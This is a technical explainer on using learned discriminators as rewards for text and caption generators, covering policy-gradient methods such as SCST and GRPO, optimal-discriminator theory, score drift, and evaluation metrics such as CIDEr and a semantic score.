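# Learned discriminators as rewards for text generation, and how their scores depart from semantic quality during training

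## What is a discriminator reward, and how does it train a text generator?

A discriminator reward is a training signal for a program that writes text, called the generator. It is a score from a second program, the discriminator, which learns from examples to score human text above the generator's text. The generator produces a caption, a sentence or a chat response, and is trained to raise its own score. The method comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014 and which had their early successes with images. Researchers applied it to sentences in 2016 and to image captions in 2017, and several groups have applied it to large language models since 2025.

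A discriminator reward uses examples of human writing, so nobody has to define what makes a sentence good. But the score comes from a model that is also being trained, usually for as long as the generator is, so a rise in the average score can have different causes. The generator may be writing better. The discriminator may have changed so that it scores the same text differently (score drift), or the generator may have found wording that raises the score without improving the text (reward hacking). Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of how the two models are trained.

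*Adversarial Semantic Alignment for Improved Image Captions* (Dognin, Melnyk and colleagues, 2018) discusses a photograph of a woman playing tennis. It comes from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with five human captions each. One of the captions for this picture is "female tennis player reaches back to swing at the ball". The generator, a captioner, receives the photograph and writes a caption one word at a time, such as "a woman playing tennis on a court". The discriminator receives the photograph and a caption and returns a number between 0 and 1, which should be high if the caption resembles what people write for such a picture. The reward is that number or a function of it, such as its logarithm.

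### Why anyone wanted a learned reward

The default way to train a captioner is likelihood training. The training program feeds in the photograph $I$ and the opening words of a human caption, and adjusts the model so that the human's next word becomes more probable. For a human caption $w_1^*, \dots, w_T^*$ the loss is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t^* \mid w_1^*, \dots, w_{t-1}^*, I).$$

Each term in the likelihood loss scores only the next word after a correct, human-written beginning. The model never has to finish a caption of its own during training, and nothing in the loss scores a finished caption. In use, it must continue from its own earlier words, including the bad ones, so errors accumulate. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) discusses this mismatch, which is usually called exposure bias. *Neural Text Generation*, a survey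 by Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), reports that the effect grows with the length of the text. It also reports that likelihood training converged faster and more reliably than its rivals and that most working systems still relied on it. Exposure bias was therefore a reason to add something after likelihood training rather than abandon it.

A second complaint was that the captions were repetitive. Likelihood training makes the probability of a sentence depend largely on whether it contains word sequences that are frequent in the training set. *Towards Diverse and Natural Image Descriptions via a Conditional GAN* (Dai, Fidler and colleagues, 2017) observed that a captioner trained this way gives almost the same sentence to any two similar pictures.

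The obvious remedy was to score whole captions with an automatic metric and train on that score. CIDEr, the usual choice, measures how many word sequences a caption shares with the human captions for the same picture. Rennie and colleagues trained on it and raised the best CIDEr result on COCO's test server from 104.9 to 114.7. But such a reward favors the most typical phrasing. When Dognin and colleagues trained a captioner on CIDEr, its CIDEr rose from 101.6 to 116.1 while the share of the vocabulary it used fell from 9.2% to 5.1%. A more serious problem is that CIDEr can rank captions in the opposite order from people. On COCO, the likelihood-trained captioner of Dai and colleagues beat the human annotators on CIDEr, 1.020 to 0.849, yet people preferred its captions only 9% of the time in side-by-side comparisons with human ones.

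Some tasks have no metric to train on. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) gives poems and chatbots as examples. A discriminator needs only a collection of human-written texts. It scores the sentence as a whole and can train further as the generator improves.

### Where the gradient stops

In an image GAN, the generator outputs pixel values, and the discriminator's score is a smooth function of them. The gradient of the score therefore shows which way to change each pixel to raise the score, and the chain rule extends this gradient to the generator's parameters.

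The chain breaks when the output is words. At each position, the captioner computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary (about ten thousand in the COCO experiments) and then draws one. If the probability of "racket" rises from 0.30 to 0.31, nearly always the same word comes out and the score doesn't change. Occasionally a different word comes out and the score jumps, so there is no slope to follow. The discriminator's gradient might point to shifting "bat" a hundredth of the way towards "racket", but as Yu and colleagues point out, the dictionary probably has no word there. They also note that the discriminator scores finished sentences, so it gives no direct indication of which words raised the score and which lowered it.

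Policy gradient methods deal with the first difficulty by leaving the score alone and differentiating the probability of the caption instead. The generator's average reward is $\sum_w p(w \mid I)\, r(w)$, a sum over all possible captions $w$. Only $p$ depends on the generator's parameters $\theta$, and since $\nabla_\theta p = p\, \nabla_\theta \log p$,

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(w)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(w)\, \nabla_\theta \log p(w \mid I) \,\big].$$

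The right-hand side is an average over captions that the generator writes itself, so even one sampled caption gives an estimate. In the basic algorithm, REINFORCE, the generator writes a caption, the discriminator scores it, and the update makes that caption more probable in proportion to the score. The score is the only information the generator receives from the discriminator.

Raw scores are a clumsy weight, however. If they all lie between 0 and 1, every caption that the generator happens to write becomes more probable, good or bad, and learning depends on the good ones getting a slightly harder push over a great many samples. The standard cure is to subtract a reference value, the baseline $b$, from the reward. Rennie and colleagues give the short proof that this is harmless on average as long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled caption:

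$$\mathbb{E}[\,b\, \nabla_\theta \log p(w \mid I)\,] = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_w p(w \mid I) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

A good baseline therefore reduces noise without changing the expected update. A fair amount of later work is about which baseline to choose.

SeqGAN, in 2016, went after the other difficulty, that of crediting single words. Suppose that the captioner has written "a woman holding a" and then draws "racket". To put a value on that word, the generator finishes the sentence $N$ times from there, the discriminator scores all $N$ results, and the average becomes the value of "racket". These are Monte Carlo completions, or rollouts:

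$$Q(w_t) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} D(\text{completion } n) \ \text{ for } t < T, \qquad Q(w_T) = D(\text{the finished sentence}).$$

A good word can now be rewarded even in a sentence that ends badly. Dai and colleagues applied this to captioning, with 16 completions per position. They had tried giving the reward only at the end of the caption, and reported vanishing gradients and very slow convergence. The drawback of completions is the extra computation. By the formula above, a 16-word caption, the longest they kept in training, needs 15 × 16 + 1 = 241 discriminator scores, 240 of which require a newly generated ending.

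### One sample against a greedy caption

Self-critical sequence training (SCST), which Rennie and colleagues proposed at the end of 2016, does without the completions. For each photograph the generator writes two captions. One is a random sample, $w^s$. The other, $\hat{w}$, is the greedy caption, which takes the most probable word at every step and is what the captioner would put out in ordinary use. The reward of the greedy caption serves as the baseline, so a sample becomes more probable only if it beats the generator's present output. The original version used CIDEr as the reward. Dognin and colleagues put the logarithm of the discriminator's score in its place, which gives the update direction

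$$\big(\log D(I, w^s) - \log D(I, \hat{w})\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log p(w^s \mid I) = \log \frac{D(I, w^s)}{D(I, \hat{w})}\, \nabla_\theta \log p(w^s \mid I).$$

The factor in front is the advantage. For the tennis photograph, suppose the greedy caption is "a woman playing tennis on a court", with a score of 0.4, and the sampled caption is "a woman swinging a racket at a ball", with a score of 0.6. The advantage is log 0.6 − log 0.4 = log 1.5, or about 0.41, so the update makes the sampled caption more probable. If the scores were swapped, the advantage would be −0.41 and the update would make the sampled caption less probable. If the sampled caption matches the greedy one, the advantage is zero and the photograph contributes nothing on that pass.

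Every word in the sample has the same advantage, 0.41, but the update does not affect them all equally. The model computes a raw value for each word and then converts these values into probabilities. The update pushes up the raw value of each chosen word by the advantage times one minus the word's current probability. If "swinging" had a probability of 0.2, its push is 0.41 × 0.8, or about 0.33. For a word already at 0.99, the push is only about 0.004.

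Because of the logarithm, the advantage depends only on the ratio of the two scores. A sample scored 0.06 against a greedy caption scored 0.04 has an advantage of 0.41, the same as 0.6 against 0.4, even though the plain difference shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02. This preserves a training signal when the discriminator gives low scores to everything the generator writes. But near zero, a tiny difference in score, whether or not it reflects anything about the captions, can produce as large an update as a much bigger difference between higher scores.

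SCST needs only two discriminator scores per photograph instead of 241, but it gives the reward at the end of the caption, which was reported to train badly. Dognin and colleagues credit the strong greedy baseline for SCST's success. To support this, they also used SCST to train a captioner without attention, with the same architecture and type of discriminator as Dai and colleagues, and training worked without any completions. The image features and data split were different, though, so this is not quite a controlled test of the baseline.

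The greedy baseline itself did not last. Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, replaced it and reported better results at no extra cost, and *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024) used the mean reward of several captions written for the same picture, still with CIDEr as the reward. Large language models now train on discriminator rewards in much this fashion, with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For one prompt the model writes a group of $G$ responses with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, and the advantage of response $i$ is

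$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R) + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The method also limits how far one update can go and penalises departure from a frozen reference model. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, sample eight responses per prompt.

If a group of four has scores 1, 1, 3 and 3, the mean is 2, the standard deviation is 1, and the advantages are −1, −1, 1 and 1. Adding 10 to every score leaves the advantages unchanged. Shrinking the gaps, to scores of 1.0, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.2, also leaves them unchanged, apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$. As Ma and colleagues note, only the order and relative spacing of scores within a group can affect the generator. GRPO removes a common shift and a common scale from the scores, while the logarithm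 in the SCST reward removes a common factor.

The reason for using a policy gradient has not changed since 2016. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the policy-gradient method GRPO because sampling a response is not differentiable. Its discriminator learns to give high scores to text from a stronger "teacher" model, GPT-5-Chat, rather than to text written by people. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) trains its discriminator to score human text high, then multiplies the discriminator's score by the result of a correctness check, so a program that fails its tests gets no reward even if it looks human-written.

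### The Gumbel relaxation

A rival approach keeps the chain rule and softens the words. At each position the captioner adds random noise $g_j$ from a Gumbel distribution to the raw value of every word $j$, divides by a temperature $\tau$, and normalises:

$$y_j = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}_j + g_j}{\tau}\right).$$

The result is a blend of the whole vocabulary, perhaps 70% "racket", 20% "bat" and small amounts of every other word. At a low temperature, it is close to a single word. The soft version feeds this blend to both the discriminator and the captioner's next step. Every operation is smooth, so the discriminator's gradient can flow back through the captioner. The straight-through version rounds the blend to a single word and feeds that to both instead, but computes the gradient as if the rounding had not happened.

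In theory, this should work better than SCST, because the generator gets a direction of change for each word instead of one number per caption. But in the soft version, the discriminator can recognize a generated caption just from its blended words, since human captions consist of whole words. In the straight-through version, the gradient is computed for a slightly different function from the one that produced the score.

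In experiments by Dognin and colleagues, Gumbel runs often became unstable after 15 epochs (passes through the training data), while SCST's gradients were smaller and varied less from batch to batch. Across four random seeds, with the same discriminator and no other reward, the standard deviation of the final CIDEr was 0.8 for SCST, 1.5 for straight-through and 3.3 for the soft version. A survey by Lu and colleagues found Gumbel-type methods much less reliable than the SeqGAN family, with text that was seldom readable. Both findings call for some caution, because each paper shares authors with the one that introduced the policy gradient method it favors (SCST or SeqGAN). But the findings agree, and all the 2025 and 2026 language-model papers discussed above also use a policy gradient.

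### What the captioning discriminator learns to reject

SeqGAN's discriminator had only one kind of negative, that is, of text it learns to score low: sentences by the generator. For captions this is not enough. A discriminator that trains only on human captions against generated ones can ignore the photograph altogether and still do well, and it would then give a high score to any fluent human sentence about anything. Dai and colleagues therefore added a second kind of negative, human captions that belong to other pictures. Dognin and colleagues use the same three groups of text, and their discriminator maximises

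$$\mathbb{E}\,\log D(I, w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\big(1 - D(I, w^s)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\big(1 - D(I, w')\big),$$

where $w$ is a human caption of image $I$, $w^s$ is a caption that the generator sampled for it, and $w'$ is a human caption picked at random from another image. The halves make the two kinds of negative together weigh as much as the positives. Chen, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Image Captioning with Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, use the same weights, while in the original version they were free parameters for the authors to tune.

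For the tennis photograph, $w$ could be the annotator's line about the player reaching back, $w^s$ the generator's "a woman playing tennis on a court", and $w'$ a caption from a different picture, "a store freezer is shown with food inside". Suppose the discriminator gives them 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. The three terms are then −0.22, −0.26 and −0.05, which total −0.53. A discriminator that scores every caption 0.5 gets −1.39, and a perfect one gets 0. The freezer caption's term is already close to 0, so further training will mainly raise the human caption's score and lower the generated one's.

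This loss trains a single score to reflect both whether a caption reads like human writing and whether it fits the picture, so a low score alone does not show which is the problem. No term in the loss measures whether a generated caption is accurate, and the caption counts as a negative even if every word is true of the photograph. In the ideal case, the score depends only on how probable a caption is among the positives compared with the negatives. This density ratio is not a measure of meaning.

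Two discriminator designs recur in this literature. The joint-embedding discriminator of Dai and colleagues encodes the image and the caption separately as vectors, takes their dot product, and maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The image vector is therefore the same whatever the caption mentions. The co-attention discriminator of Dognin and colleagues relates the image to the caption before it forms the two vectors. It divides the image into a 14 × 14 grid, relates each of the 196 cells to each word, and uses the result to weight both cells and words. If the caption contains "racket", for example, the cells that contain the racket can count for more. The discriminator then takes the dot product of the two vectors and maps it to a value between 0 and 1, as in the joint-embedding design.

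### The usual schedule

Nobody starts the two models against each other from scratch. An untrained generator produces word salad, the discriminator learns to reject it at once, and the scores stop being informative. Lu and colleagues illustrate this with a discriminator that gives "I have a pen." a score of 0.99999 and "I have pen a." a score of 0.0000000001. The ranking is right, but a generator whose samples all score close to zero has next to nothing to learn from. Hence the order that Chen and colleagues set out in full and that most captioning work follows:

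1. The generator goes through likelihood training on human captions, for 20 epochs in Dai and colleagues and 25 in Chen and colleagues.
2. The generator writes a set of captions, and the discriminator trains on these together with the matched and mismatched human captions. This took 5 epochs in Dai and colleagues, 10 in Chen and colleagues and 15 in a joint-embedding run by Dognin and colleagues.
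3. The two then alternate. The generator takes one or more policy gradient steps on the discriminator's current scores, after which the discriminator takes one or more steps with newly generated captions among its negatives. Dai and colleagues alternate one step for one step.

During the third stage, many captioning systems mix a word-overlap metric into the reward to keep captions close to the human references. Dognin and colleagues do this in some runs, using log D plus five times CIDEr as the reward. Chen and colleagues use a weighted average of the discriminator's score and the metric.

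The language-model versions shorten the early stages. Chi and colleagues warm up both models together for one epoch, then train them adversarially for two. On their main test set, where GPT-4o graded the responses, the full method scored 50.8. It scored 49.7 without the generator's warm-up and 49.0 without the discriminator's, slightly below the 49.2 from plain training on the teacher's text. They update the generator before the discriminator. Ma and colleagues reverse the order, so the discriminator has just trained on a sample of such responses when it scores each group.

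A co-trained discriminator keeps training during the third stage. A frozen discriminator stops training after the second stage and then only supplies scores, like the fixed reward model in ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. SeqGAN and the captioning systems described here all co-train their discriminators, so the generator's reward changes slightly from one round to the next.

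## What does the score measure, and why does it change for the same sentence?

Each time the discriminator trains on newly generated captions, its score for an older caption can change, even though the caption and its photograph are the same. We can calculate the size and direction of the change by working out what score a discriminator would give if it had learned everything it could from its examples.

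### The optimal score

The simplest discriminator trains on equal amounts of human and generated text. Suppose a photograph has equal numbers of human and generated captions, and one caption appears 20 times among the human ones and 5 times among the generated ones. The 25 copies are identical, so the discriminator gives them all the same score, and the best score is the fraction that people wrote, 20/25 = 0.8.

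Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proved the general rule. Let $p(w)$ be the probability that a person writes text $w$, and $g(w)$ the probability that the generator does. The discriminator maximises a sum over all texts, to which $w$ contributes

$$p(w) \log D(w) + g(w) \log\big(1 - D(w)\big).$$

A discriminator with no limits on its form can set each $D(w)$ separately, so each term has its own maximum. The derivative, $p/D - g/(1-D)$, is zero at

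$$D^*(w) = \frac{p(w)}{p(w) + g(w)}.$$

The odds $D^*/(1-D^*)$ equal the density ratio $p/g$. *Ultra-Fast Language Generation via Discrete Diffusion Divergence Instruct* (2025) and *Distribution Matching Distillation for Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) both train text generators using a discriminator to estimate this ratio, and build their rewards from its logarithm.

If the density ratio for a text is 4, people write it four times as often as the generator does, and the generator would match them by making it four times as probable. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026), a paper on image models, uses this correction to find the ideal reward for a generator that is also penalized for departing from its starting distribution. With a penalty of the right strength, the best final distribution is the starting distribution multiplied by $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward. If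 $r$ is the logarithm of the density ratio, the product is exactly the target distribution. But the ratio is correct only for the generator it was calculated for, so it is out of date as soon as that generator changes.

Once the generator matches people exactly, $g = p$ and every text scores 0.5, so the score carries no information about any sentence. Goodfellow and colleagues show that $g = p$ is the only optimum of the game. At this optimum, a caption that one person in ten would write gets the same score as one that only one in a million would write, and a careless human caption gets the same score as a careful one.

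The average score over generated text has a ceiling for the same reason. Damani and colleagues show that, with an optimal discriminator, the average equals $\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{4}\Delta$, where $\Delta$ measures the distance between the two distributions and ranges from 0 to 2. The ceiling is therefore $\tfrac{1}{2}$, and an average of 0.7 indicates a suboptimal discriminator rather than an excellent generator.

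### With mismatched captions among the negatives

The captioning loss splits the weight of the negatives between generated captions and human captions from other pictures. If $m(w)$ is the probability of drawing caption $w$ from another picture, the same steps give

$$D^*(I, w) = \frac{p(w \mid I)}{p(w \mid I) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, g(w \mid I) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, m(w)}.$$

In *Generate the corresponding Image from Text Description using Modified GAN-CLS Algorithm*, Gong and Xia (2018) derived a formula of this form for the reverse task of generating an image from a caption.

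For a perfect generator, the formula reduces to $2/(3 + m/p)$. People write "female tennis player reaches back to swing at the ball" almost only for pictures of tennis, so $m/p$ is close to 0 and the score is close to 2/3. A generic caption such as "a woman standing outside" fits many pictures. It scores 0.57 if people write it half as often for a random picture as for this one, and 0.5 if they write it equally often for both. A caption about a store freezer scores close to 0. So even with a perfect generator, this discriminator can rank captions by how much more often people write them for this picture than for others.

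The mismatched captions also shift the generator's target. Gong and Xia found that the optimum is $g = 2p - m$ with mismatched examples and $g = p$ without them. For the freezer caption under the tennis photograph, $2p - m$ is negative, so it can't be a probability. If negative values are ruled out, the optimum is where all captions the generator still writes have the same score. When different pictures have few captions in common, that generator is close to the human distribution, with scores near 2/3, but it writes generic captions less often than people do. This bias is fairly welcome in captioning, given the complaint about repetitive captions.

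### An unchanged caption with a falling score

Suppose that 2 people in 100 would caption the tennis photograph "a woman playing tennis on a court", so $p$ is 0.02, and that hardly anyone writes this for other pictures, so $m$ is negligible. The table shows the optimal score as the generator uses the caption more often.

| Generator's probability | Density ratio $p/g$ | Score, generated negatives only | Score, captioning loss | Logarithm of the captioning score |
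|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.33 | −1.10 |

The generator writes the caption a twentieth as often as people do in the first row and four times as often in the last. The caption's score falls from 0.98 to 0.33 because of this change, although the caption is just as accurate and 2 people in 100 would still write it. Someone who watched only the score might wrongly conclude that the caption was bad or that the discriminator had broken down.

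A rise in the score can mislead in the same way. If the generator's probability of producing the caption falls from 0.08 to 0.02, the score doubles even though the caption is no better.

This kind of drift is useful in training. The generator's probabilities must sum to 1, so overusing one caption means underusing others. The underused captions then score higher, and the next updates make them more likely. CIDEr doesn't correct overuse this way, because a caption's CIDEr score stays the same however often the generator repeats it. Damani and colleagues rely on the discriminator to penalize features that appear suspiciously often in generated text.

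The effect of this change on the generator depends on which function of the score is used as the reward. In the table, the score falls by about a third of a point at each step, while its logarithm falls by 0.38 at the first step and 0.69 at the second. Damani and colleagues compare four functions and show that, with an optimal discriminator, each makes the average reward track a different measure of distance from the human distribution. The log odds, for example, correspond to the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, but they have no upper or lower limit, so a few extreme texts can dominate an update. Damani and colleagues use the plain score, which stays between 0 and 1.

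### Scores from pairwise comparisons

Ma and colleagues train their discriminator on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one from the teacher model and one from the generator. The discriminator gives each response a score $r$, which can be any number. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of pairwise comparisons, converts the two scores into the probability that response $i$ came from the teacher, $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$.

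Any two responses $i$ and $j$ can meet in two ways. Either the teacher wrote $i$ and the generator wrote $j$, which has probability $p_i g_j$, or the reverse, with probability $p_j g_i$. (Here $p$ is the teacher's distribution.) As with the 25 copies of the caption, the best estimate is the share of cases in which the teacher wrote $i$:

$$\sigma(r_i - r_j) = \frac{p_i g_j}{p_i g_j + p_j g_i}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r_i - r_j = \log\frac{p_i}{g_i} - \log\frac{p_j}{g_j}.$$

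One formula satisfies this for every pair of responses to a prompt $x$:

$$r^*(x, y) = \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{g(y \mid x)} + c(x).$$

The optimal score is again a density ratio, now on a logarithmic scale, plus a constant that can differ from prompt to prompt.

Ma and colleagues illustrate this with two kinds of response, A and B. The teacher gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the generator does the opposite. An optimal discriminator scores A higher than B by log 4 − log ¼ = log 16, or about 2.77. If the generator learns to give A 80% of the time too, this gap falls to zero, even though the teacher still gives A four times as often as B.

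Training does not determine the constant $c(x)$, because adding 5 to every score for a prompt leaves every comparison, and so the loss, unchanged. A pairwise score therefore has no natural zero, and its average can drift during training for reasons unrelated to the text. Only score differences between responses to the same prompt are meaningful.

### Which changes reach the generator

GRPO cancels a constant offset in the scores, even if that offset changes during training, and SCST cancels a common factor. Score drift therefore affects training only if it changes how the texts for the same prompt or picture score relative to one another.

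Suppose the generator writes both the sampled and the greedy caption as often as people do. With negligible $m$, each scores 0.67 and the advantage is zero. If the generator then becomes four times as likely to write each one, both scores fall to 0.33 and the advantage is still zero. But if only the sampled caption becomes four times as likely, its score falls to 0.33 while the greedy caption's stays at 0.67. The advantage is then log ½, or −0.69, and the update makes the sampled caption less probable. The sampled caption's score falls by the same amount in both cases, so that fall alone doesn't show whether the advantage has changed.

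SCST cancels only a common factor in the scores, whereas a change in the generator changes the odds, so its effect does not fully cancel. Take two captions with odds of 20 and 5. Their scores are 0.95 and 0.83, and the first caption's advantage, the difference in log scores, is 0.13. If both odds fall tenfold, to 2 and 0.5, the scores are 0.67 and 0.33 and the advantage is 0.69. The first caption's odds are still four times the second's, but its advantage is about five times as large as before. This cannot happen with pairwise scores and GRPO, because a common factor in the density ratio adds the same amount to every score, and that amount cancels.

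When the discriminator is combined with another reward, a shift common to all its scores can also change the advantages. Damani and colleagues use a correctness check that always gives wrong answers 0, and their version of GRPO subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. If two correct answers score 0.6 and 0.8 and two wrong ones score 0, the advantages are 0.25, 0.45, −0.35 and −0.35. If the discriminator lowers both of its scores by 0.4, the advantages become 0.05, 0.25, −0.15 and −0.15. The gap between the two correct answers stays at 0.2, but the average gap between correct and wrong answers falls from 0.7 to 0.3, so the incentive to be correct shrinks by more than half.

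Real discriminators differ by more than a common shift. Ma and colleagues had two finished discriminators, one of which had trained partly on older responses, score the same eight responses to each of 128 prompts. If the scores had differed only by an offset and a scale for each prompt, the rankings would have matched perfectly. The average rank correlation within a prompt was 0.803, and the correlation of the standardised scores was 0.846. So the choice of negatives had changed the order and spacing of the scores, and GRPO passes those changes on to the generator. However, this is a single pair of discriminators, and each had trained alongside a different generator.

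### How far real discriminators are from the optimum

The formulas above assume a discriminator that can represent any function, has unlimited examples and has fully adapted to the current generator. No real discriminator meets these conditions. Even if the generator stopped changing, the score of a fixed text would keep changing until the discriminator finished learning.

*Approximation and Convergence Properties of Generative Adversarial Learning* (2017) explains that when the discriminator is a neural network of fixed size, which cannot represent every possible function, the human distribution may not be the only optimum. For example, a discriminator that measured only length could not tell human text from the output of any generator that produced the same mix of lengths, whatever the words. When Damani and colleagues gave a discriminator the full text of short stories, it relied heavily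 on length, and the length of the generated stories swung widely during training. The density ratio suggests why. If the score depends on length, the generator shifts to whatever length scores well, that length becomes too common, and its score falls. Training was steadier when the discriminator was given summaries of plot, style and tone instead.

A discriminator can tell the two kinds of text apart accurately and still estimate the ratio poorly. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* warns that a discriminator may separate them by some irrelevant artifact. It would then make few classification errors, but its scores would reflect little that anyone cares about.

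Limited data is also a problem. With five human captions per photograph, a caption that 2% of people would write has only about a 10% chance of being among them. For the other 90% of such captions, the discriminator has no positive example for that picture and must score them based on similar captions and pictures. If it memorises the five captions instead, it will give low scores to ordinary human captions that happen to be missing. Goodfellow and colleagues gave two reasons not to train the discriminator to its optimum in each round: this overfitting and the computation required.

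Even the optimal score is hardly usable for long texts. If people are 10% more likely than the generator to choose each word of a text, the density ratio for a ten-word caption is $1.1^{10}$, about 2.6, and the score with generated negatives only is 0.72. For a 200-word response, the ratio is about 190 million and the score is practically 1. Small differences per word multiply until nearly every long text scores close to 0 or 1, and a text that one side would never write scores exactly 0 or 1. The pairwise version's logarithmic scale makes the scores less extreme, turning the ratio of 190 million into a score of about 19. *Distribution Matching Distillation for Continuous Diffusion Language Models* avoids zero probabilities by adding random noise to the numerical representations of both kinds of text.

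A usable reward for long text therefore depends on a discriminator that falls short of its optimum and gives similar scores to similar texts. Damani and colleagues deliberately limit theirs by updating it only when its accuracy on the latest generated batch is below 80%. The score then no longer equals the density ratio. It also depends on which texts the discriminator treats as similar, and there is no formula for that.

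Finally, the discriminator can lag behind the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues expected it to stay near its optimum as long as the generator changed slowly enough. If the generator's probability for the tennis caption jumps from 0.02 to 0.08 before the discriminator has adapted, the caption still scores 0.67 when it should score 0.33, and the score does not yet discourage the generator from writing it even more often. Ma and colleagues measured how often their discriminator ranked the teacher's response above a fresh one from the generator. In one ordinary run of 748 updates, the average was 89%, but it fell below 50% six times, with a low of 41%. At those points, the discriminator rewarded the generator's response above the teacher's more often than not, whereas an optimal discriminator would not do worse than chance, apart from sampling noise.

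### Likeness is not accuracy

Even a perfect discriminator's score doesn't depend on whether the text is true. One annotator described the tennis player as "a woman in a gray top". Suppose 2% of people misremembered the top as blue, and the generator made that mistake exactly as often. The false caption would score 0.67, the same as an equally common true one.

The score doesn't measure usefulness either. A long caption describing the player's stance and the state of the court might be best for a blind reader. But if annotators almost never write such captions, say one time in 100,000, and the generator writes them one time in 1,000, the optimal score is about 0.02. When the positives come from a teacher model, as in Ma and colleagues, the teacher's mistakes also count as text to imitate.

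Damani and colleagues trained a model to repair faulty programs, with human repairs as the positive examples and the discriminator's score as the only reward. The model's repairs became more like human ones, in that the changes were small, but they worked no more often than before. The size of a change is visible in the examples, but judging whether a repair works requires understanding the program. Damani and colleagues reason that if the discriminator had learned to recognise working repairs, its score would have acted as a correctness check and accuracy would have risen.

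People mostly describe what is in front of them. Few annotators would write that the tennis player is holding a baseball bat, so that caption has a low human probability and, unless the generator almost never writes it either, a low score. The mismatched captions strengthen this connection between score and accuracy by lowering the score of anything that people write mainly for other pictures. Dai and colleagues concluded that their discriminator agreed with human evaluation better than existing metrics did. Errors are also easier for a discriminator to detect in captions than in programs, since many caption errors are obvious from the picture.

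I think the reply is right about captions, but how much the score reflects accuracy depends on the generator. For example, 2% of people might write a particular true caption and 0.02% a particular false one. While the generator gives each a probability of 1%, the optimal scores are 0.80 and 0.04, so the score is a good guide to which is true. Once the generator writes each caption as often as people do, both score 0.67. The generator now rarely writes the false caption, as it should, but the score no longer distinguishes it from the true one.

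## How can semantic quality be measured without the discriminator?

The discriminator's score for a caption depends on how often the current generator writes that caption, so it cannot show whether captions are becoming more accurate. An independent measure should give the same caption the same value throughout training. It must not be used in training, to rule out reward hacking, and it must take the photograph into account, because a fluent caption can be false. Its values must also agree with people's judgments. Human ratings come closest to meeting these conditions, but collecting them for thousands of captions at every stage of training is slow and expensive, so researchers mostly use automatic measures.

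### Word-overlap metrics

The usual metrics compare a generated caption with several human captions of the same picture, called references. *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation* (Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024) found 71 automatic metrics in 314 papers, but the vast majority of the papers relied on five: BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE, CIDEr and SPICE.

BLEU measures what fraction of the caption's word sequences, usually one to four words long, also occur in the references. It penalizes short captions but does not directly measure how much of the references' content is missing. METEOR and ROUGE give more weight to covering that content, and METEOR also accepts synonyms and words with the same stem. CIDEr gives less weight to word sequences that are common throughout the dataset, so "racket" counts for more than "a woman". SPICE converts each caption into objects, attributes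 and relations, such as "woman", "gray top" and "woman holding racket", and compares these. It is less sensitive to phrasing but, as Dai and colleagues note, ignores whether the sentence sounds natural.

None of the five metrics uses the photograph. The human captions of the tennis picture don't mention the player's shoes, for example, so "white shoes" and "red shoes" both fail to match, whichever is true. Two good captions can also score very differently. Dai and colleagues show a photograph that one annotator described as "a woman holding a skateboard on a street" (CIDEr 1.49) and another as "three women one with a skateboard outside a store" (CIDEr 0.36).

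Word overlap also favors captions that leave out detail. *Distribution Aware Metrics for Conditional Natural Language Generation* (Chan, Ni and colleagues, 2022) describes a COCO photograph whose five references variously mention a red robe, a flowered shawl, a man cooking and the direction in which two people are looking. Ten samples from a leading captioner all read "A woman sitting in a kitchen next to a man". This caption contains only what most of the references share, which is safe because any further detail might not be in the references and would then lower the score.

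People don't write this way, so their captions score badly. Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara (2025), in *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*, scored one human caption per COCO picture against the other human captions for that picture and got a CIDEr of 87.6, compared with 146.0 for the captioner BLIP-2. Long captions do even worse. LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose model that accepts images and text, had a CIDEr of 69.6 when asked for brief descriptions, which averaged 14.5 words. When it was free to write at length, its captions averaged 49.5 words and its CIDEr fell to 0.3.

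### How the semantic score works

Dognin and colleagues proposed the semantic score, which needs no reference captions and is not used to train the generator or the discriminator. The score comes from a retrieval model that matches photographs with sentences, and it compares the photograph and the caption directly.

An image-recognition network, ResNet-101, turns the photograph into a vector $y$ of about 15,000 numbers. A second method, which starts from word2vec, turns the caption into a vector $x$. Word2vec gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, so "racket" should be closer to "tennis" than to "freezer". It also covers words that never occur in COCO captions, so the model can score captions that contain them.

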